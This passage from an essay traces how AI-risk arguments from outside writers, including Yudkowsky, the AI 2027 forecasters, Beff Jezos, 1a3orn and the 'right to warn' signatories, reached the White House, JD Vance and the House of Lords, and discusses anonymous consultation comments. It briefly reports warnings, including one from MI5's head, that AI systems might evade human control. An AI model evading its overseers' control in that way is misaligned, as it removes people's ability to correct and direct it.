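The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, raised the article at a White House briefing. He said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die" (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and she and others laughed. She answered that the government had a comprehensive process in place and had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights the previous October.

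Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes the sentence more fully. Yudkowsky had written that the most likely result of building "a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current circumstances was that everyone would die. Doocy's question left out "most likely" and attributed the danger to AI development in general. Yudkowsky was hardly cautious himself, since he went on to call this outcome obvious, but an official answering him would have needed to know that he was talking about superhuman AI.

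Jean-Pierre heard one phrase from Yudkowsky's article, which puts the article at the first level. When she said "We have seen the letter", she meant the letter he had refused to sign. The transcript contains no evidence that anyone in the White House had read his article.

The article got his argument into the briefing room, which his 2022 LessWrong posts making much the same case apparently had not done. Commenters on the EA Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* disagreed about whether its tone would alienate outsiders, and one sent it to four friends with no connection to the field to find out. The laughter suggests that the argument did sound absurd to some people, but they were reacting to six words of the article and to Doocy's delivery.

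### The vice president and AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached a more senior official two years later. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario on his podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat then interviewed Vice President JD Vance for the same podcast. According to Catholic World Report (2025), they spoke in Rome, where both were attending the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV. Vance said he hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

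Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Vance's own word is good evidence that he saw the text. The evidence that he repeated its argument is weak, because Douthat was the one who brought up a pause. One critic concluded that the scenario had failed, since its plot about an arms race with China had evidently made a deeper impression than its warning about AI. A defender thought it remarkable that a vice president hadn't dismissed a pause outright, and pointed out that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. If so, Vance would probably have worried about China without reading *AI 2027*, and his answer is weak evidence of the scenario's effect in either direction.

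The AI researcher Gary Marcus goes much further in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, arguing that the United States built its national AI policy around an idea that was never grounded in sound analysis. He says many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington's. This would be influence at the fourth level, but his evidence is mostly that the talking points are similar. He may be right about how the ideas reached the White House, which he thinks takes its cues from a handful of popular podcasts. He says these podcasts promoted *AI 2027* and refused to let him rebut it.

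Marcus also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry when the forecast moved to a later date. That would suggest he had taken the original date seriously, though he might also have welcomed a reason to dismiss the forecasters.

### How the date changed in the retelling

Much of the confusion about the forecast came from mixing up the most likely year with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the total passes 50%. A journalist who compares the most likely year published last year with the median published this year will report a three-year delay, although the forecast hasn't changed.

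According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers overstated the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast by measuring it from 2027, the year of the scenario. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. That is a delay of about two and a half years, and measuring from 2027 adds another year. His median had already moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, so readers who knew his record would have expected further changes.

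Newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's settings. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the website had labelled the results as his, but journalists assumed they belonged to the more prominent Kokotajlo. The group eventually made Kokotajlo's settings the default so that the site would match what journalists wrote. Lifland thought the title *AI 2027* had helped focus attention on that one year more than the forecasters had expected.

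The forecast dates have since moved back towards the original ones. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed their own, later dates to the 2025 forecast, wrote that the *AI 2027* forecasters drifted towards its position during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. An official who stopped following the story when Marcus announced the postponement would now have an outdated impression of the forecast.

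### Speeches in the House of Lords

The clearest cases from 2026 come from Britain. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate in the House of Lords on whether advanced AI would stay controllable. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, he thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare the speech. He called it "a company working in this area", which a listener could easily have taken to mean an AI developer.

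Two weeks later a member asked how the government was preparing for the risks that "analyses such as AI 2027" had highlighted. In the answer, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and did not mention the forecast. The question alone puts *AI 2027* at the second level.

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Lord Stevenson, who wanted assurance that the government would not suppress the technology, said he had written his speech himself without consulting any person or machine.

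The demands in these debates are close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2023, but the peers supported them by quoting more prestigious people, including the head of MI5, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Baroness Foster said modern AI systems are "grown" rather than built piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and so does Chris Olah of Anthropic. The comparison could have reached her from either source through a briefing. When an idea has this many respectable sources, nobody can say how much of its success is due to the amateurs who argued for it early.

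A claim attributed to a well-known person could still be inaccurate. Lord Fairfax told the House that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. Amodei had given those figures in a 2023 interview for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which could include disasters that most people survive.

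The minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered no moratorium and would not speculate about legislation. Some peers who shared the worry also rejected a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, thought it would be unenforceable. ControlAI's campaign has still grown. In January Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed it, and by July Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supportive lawmakers. The argument has been repeated many times, but the record doesn't show that it led to a government decision.

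The AI 2027 forecasters have begun to recommend policies. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on their plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States, China and other powers. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Beff Jezos

Pseudonymous writers have also helped the opponents of regulation. The X account Beff Jezos promoted effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI and other technologies as fast as they can. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argues that slowing AI down will cost lives. In place of footnotes, it ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work readers should consult, including Beff Jezos, Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

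Forbes identified the account's owner that December as Guillaume Verdon, and he confirmed it. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded a company to build hardware for AI. His followers learned that he had better technical credentials than most anonymous-looking accounts and that he stood to gain if the world built AI quickly. His pseudonym had hidden both facts, which were relevant to how far they should trust him.

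Andreessen had access to government through Krishnan, the White House adviser, who had been a partner at Andreessen's firm since 2021. The Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan* calls him a key architect of the administration's AI Action Plan. But Andreessen had money in AI companies and didn't need a pseudonymous account to persuade him that regulation was a bad idea. The manifesto shows that Beff Jezos had an admirer with access to officials, but not that any official read the posts or changed a policy because of them.

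### A review of the evidence on bioterrorism

The best-known policy work by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had no such admirer. "Propaganda or Science", published on LessWrong in November 2023, reviews the evidence that open models could help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers release an open model's weights, the numbers it runs on, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued against openly releasing the most capable models.

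Most of the citations led back to one classroom experiment, in which students used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic. The experiment had no control group, so there was no way to tell whether the chatbots helped the students more than a search engine would have. The best remaining evidence was a statement by Anthropic about tests that outsiders could not examine. 1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all the weak papers.

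A pseudonymous writer can do this sort of work as well as anyone, because readers can follow the same citations. The criticism of the experiment gained support in January 2024, when the research organisation RAND published a study that did include a comparison group. It found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Neither result establishes what later models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help.

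The claims 1a3orn examined had reached the US Senate by July 2023, when Amodei told a subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack, but no official seems to have publicly cited 1a3orn's review. A year after that testimony, a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, which is close to what 1a3orn had argued. However, well-known academics had made similar points under their own names in the agency's public consultation, so the review may not have influenced its conclusion.

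### Insiders who withhold their names

In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. They wanted companies to end agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and protect staff from retaliation. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed the letter.

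Seven people signed the letter with their names, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, who later defended titotal's choice of title. The other six were listed as "Anonymous", with their current or former employer. All four current OpenAI employees were anonymous, so if the letter had accepted only real names, none of its signers would have still worked at the company it mainly concerned.

Beff Jezos and 1a3orn earned attention through what they wrote under a lasting pseudonym. The six unnamed signatories had no such record. They mattered because of their jobs, and readers had reason to believe they held those jobs because people with reputations to lose had signed the same letter. Kokotajlo and the other former OpenAI staff could tell whether someone was a real colleague, and a fake signatory would have discredited them all. This is close to Goldberg's security wall, in which a trusted group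 takes responsibility for anonymous statements. Readers also had to take fairly little on the signatories' word. The signatories argued that staff needed a safe way to speak, and the missing names helped make that argument.

An unnamed insider can't easily testify before lawmakers, though. William Saunders, one of the letter's named signatories, testified when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing with AI insiders in September 2024. California has since passed a law that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The signatories had asked for similar protections, but so had many other people.

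### What carriers add and leave out

In nearly all these cases, somebody with a name, money or an office carried the idea part of the way.

| Text or account | Known carriers | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | *Time*, then a television reporter | The press secretary heard a quotation (level 1) |
| *AI 2027* | A columnist, podcasts, a member of the Lords | Vance said he had read it (1), and a member of the Lords named it (2) |
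| Beff Jezos | A wealthy investor | None |
| 1a3orn's review | None | None |
| "Right to warn" letter | Named colleagues, three scientists | Senators heard a named signatory testify (1) |

People who pass on a writer's claims leave things out, and can easily omit the writer's doubts. *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said that the forecasters "acknowledge their uncertainty, but look at the news", and then called the scenario a timeline to take seriously. The sentence is accurate, but it mentions the uncertainty only to set it aside. The original research also included dissent from FutureSearch's forecasters, who expected company incentives and government intervention to slow things down, but accounts of the research rarely included it.

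A forecast is more likely to lose its main caveat the more times it is retold. If each person has a 70% chance of passing the caveat on, it has a 24% chance of surviving four retellings (0.7⁴). The date in "AI 2027" will almost certainly survive, since it is in the title.

Corrections are less likely than caveats to reach governments, because they come later and are less interesting. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The critique by titotal appeared in June, and the forecasters published the corrected figures in December. Vance therefore read the scenario while its supporting model still contained the bug, and there is no public evidence that anyone told him about the correction.

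Politicians who repeat outside arguments can also add scrutiny and disclosure. A member of the Lords who repeats a campaign's argument has to defend it against other members and a minister. Lord Clement-Jones began his January speech by declaring that he advises a law firm on AI regulation. The peers who thanked ControlAI disclosed its help, although none said who funds the group.

### Whether officials should listen

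Outsiders can raise a danger long before any institution has a reason to. *Time*'s introduction dates Yudkowsky's work on AI risk to 2001. More than two decades later, the head of MI5 warned that AI systems might evade human control, a warning the Lords debated in January 2026. An official who waits for the security services or a majority of professors will hear about a new risk late. But acting on Yudkowsky's early forecasts would have meant preparing for superhuman AI to arrive by about 2010, and many other early warnings must have been forgotten because nothing came of them.

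People who don't work in the industry also have less reason to exaggerate or conceal. The peers relied heavily on warnings from the heads of AI companies, who may believe them but also benefit when politicians think their products are immensely powerful. Marcus similarly compares *AI 2027* to marketing material for the companies it warns about. His objection is to the scenario's effects, so it would apply even if the forecasters had no financial interest.

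Officials can't confirm that a pseudonymous writer is independent. Because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used his own name on his 2024 essay about the imminent arrival of advanced AI, Lawfare could object that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Verdon's readers couldn't check for a similar conflict of interest until Forbes identified him. 1a3orn criticised other people's funding, but readers have no way to look up 1a3orn's. This doesn't weaken the review, because anyone can check its citations, but it would matter if 1a3orn offered a personal judgement about which law to pass.

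Officials also can't hold a pseudonymous writer to account. A Senate committee can question a named witness under oath, and prosecutors can charge one who lies, but the owner of a pseudonymous account can stop replying. For arguments and calculations, a government would do better to have its own experts check the work than to investigate the writer. Two critics found the main faults in the *AI 2027* model in a few months of spare time. A government department could have hired someone to do the same before a minister relied on the model.

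### Anonymous comments in official consultations

US agencies must consider relevant comments on a proposed regulation, and the main federal website for submitting them lets people comment anonymously. An agency would therefore have to treat a good argument from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn much as it would treat one from a professor.

The European Commission asks people to log in to its consultation website, but lets them keep their names off their published comments. Committees of the British Parliament ask for a name and contact details, but will consider a request to publish evidence without them. In both systems, officials have some idea who sent a comment that is published without a name, and can ask the sender questions.

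The American rule is more open and easier to abuse. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. A single college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. Repeated wording made such campaigns easy to spot, but language models can word each comment differently. An agency can protect itself by reading comments for new facts and arguments and ignoring how many there are, since a sound objection counts once however many people send it.

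This works less well for testimony. If an unnamed engineer writes that a laboratory skipped a safety test, the agency needs to know whether the engineer worked there. Under the European and British arrangements, officials could ask unnamed contributors to disclose their employers and funders in confidence, which could cover this case and also help with conflicts of interest. Officials could then add a short note to the published comment, such as "works for an AI developer" or "no declared funding from the industry".
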